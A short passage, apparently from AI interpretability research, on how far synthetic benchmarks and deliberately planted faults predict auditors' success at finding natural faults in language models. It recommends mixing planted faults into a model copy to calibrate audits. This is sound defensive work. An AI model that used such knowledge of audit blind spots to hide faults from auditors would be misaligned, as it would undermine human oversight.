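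*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on behaviours implanted by narrow training vary considerably with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits extend to natural behaviours. A neuron added by hand might be easier to find than a fault that arose during training, because nothing else in the network depends on the added neuron.

Some evidence suggests that synthetic tests can predict which methods work better. In *SynthSAEBench*, as in real language models, supervised probes beat dictionaries, and the dictionaries that reconstruct best do not have the best features. This supports using such tests to compare methods, but not to predict error rates in a real model.

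Auditors can reduce the gap by planting a few faults in a copy of the model under audit and mixing them with its natural apparent errors. If they miss half of the planted misrepresentations, their failure to find natural ones is weak evidence that the model has none. If they find nearly all of them, that failure is stronger evidence, but mainly about natural faults similar in kind and strength to the planted ones.
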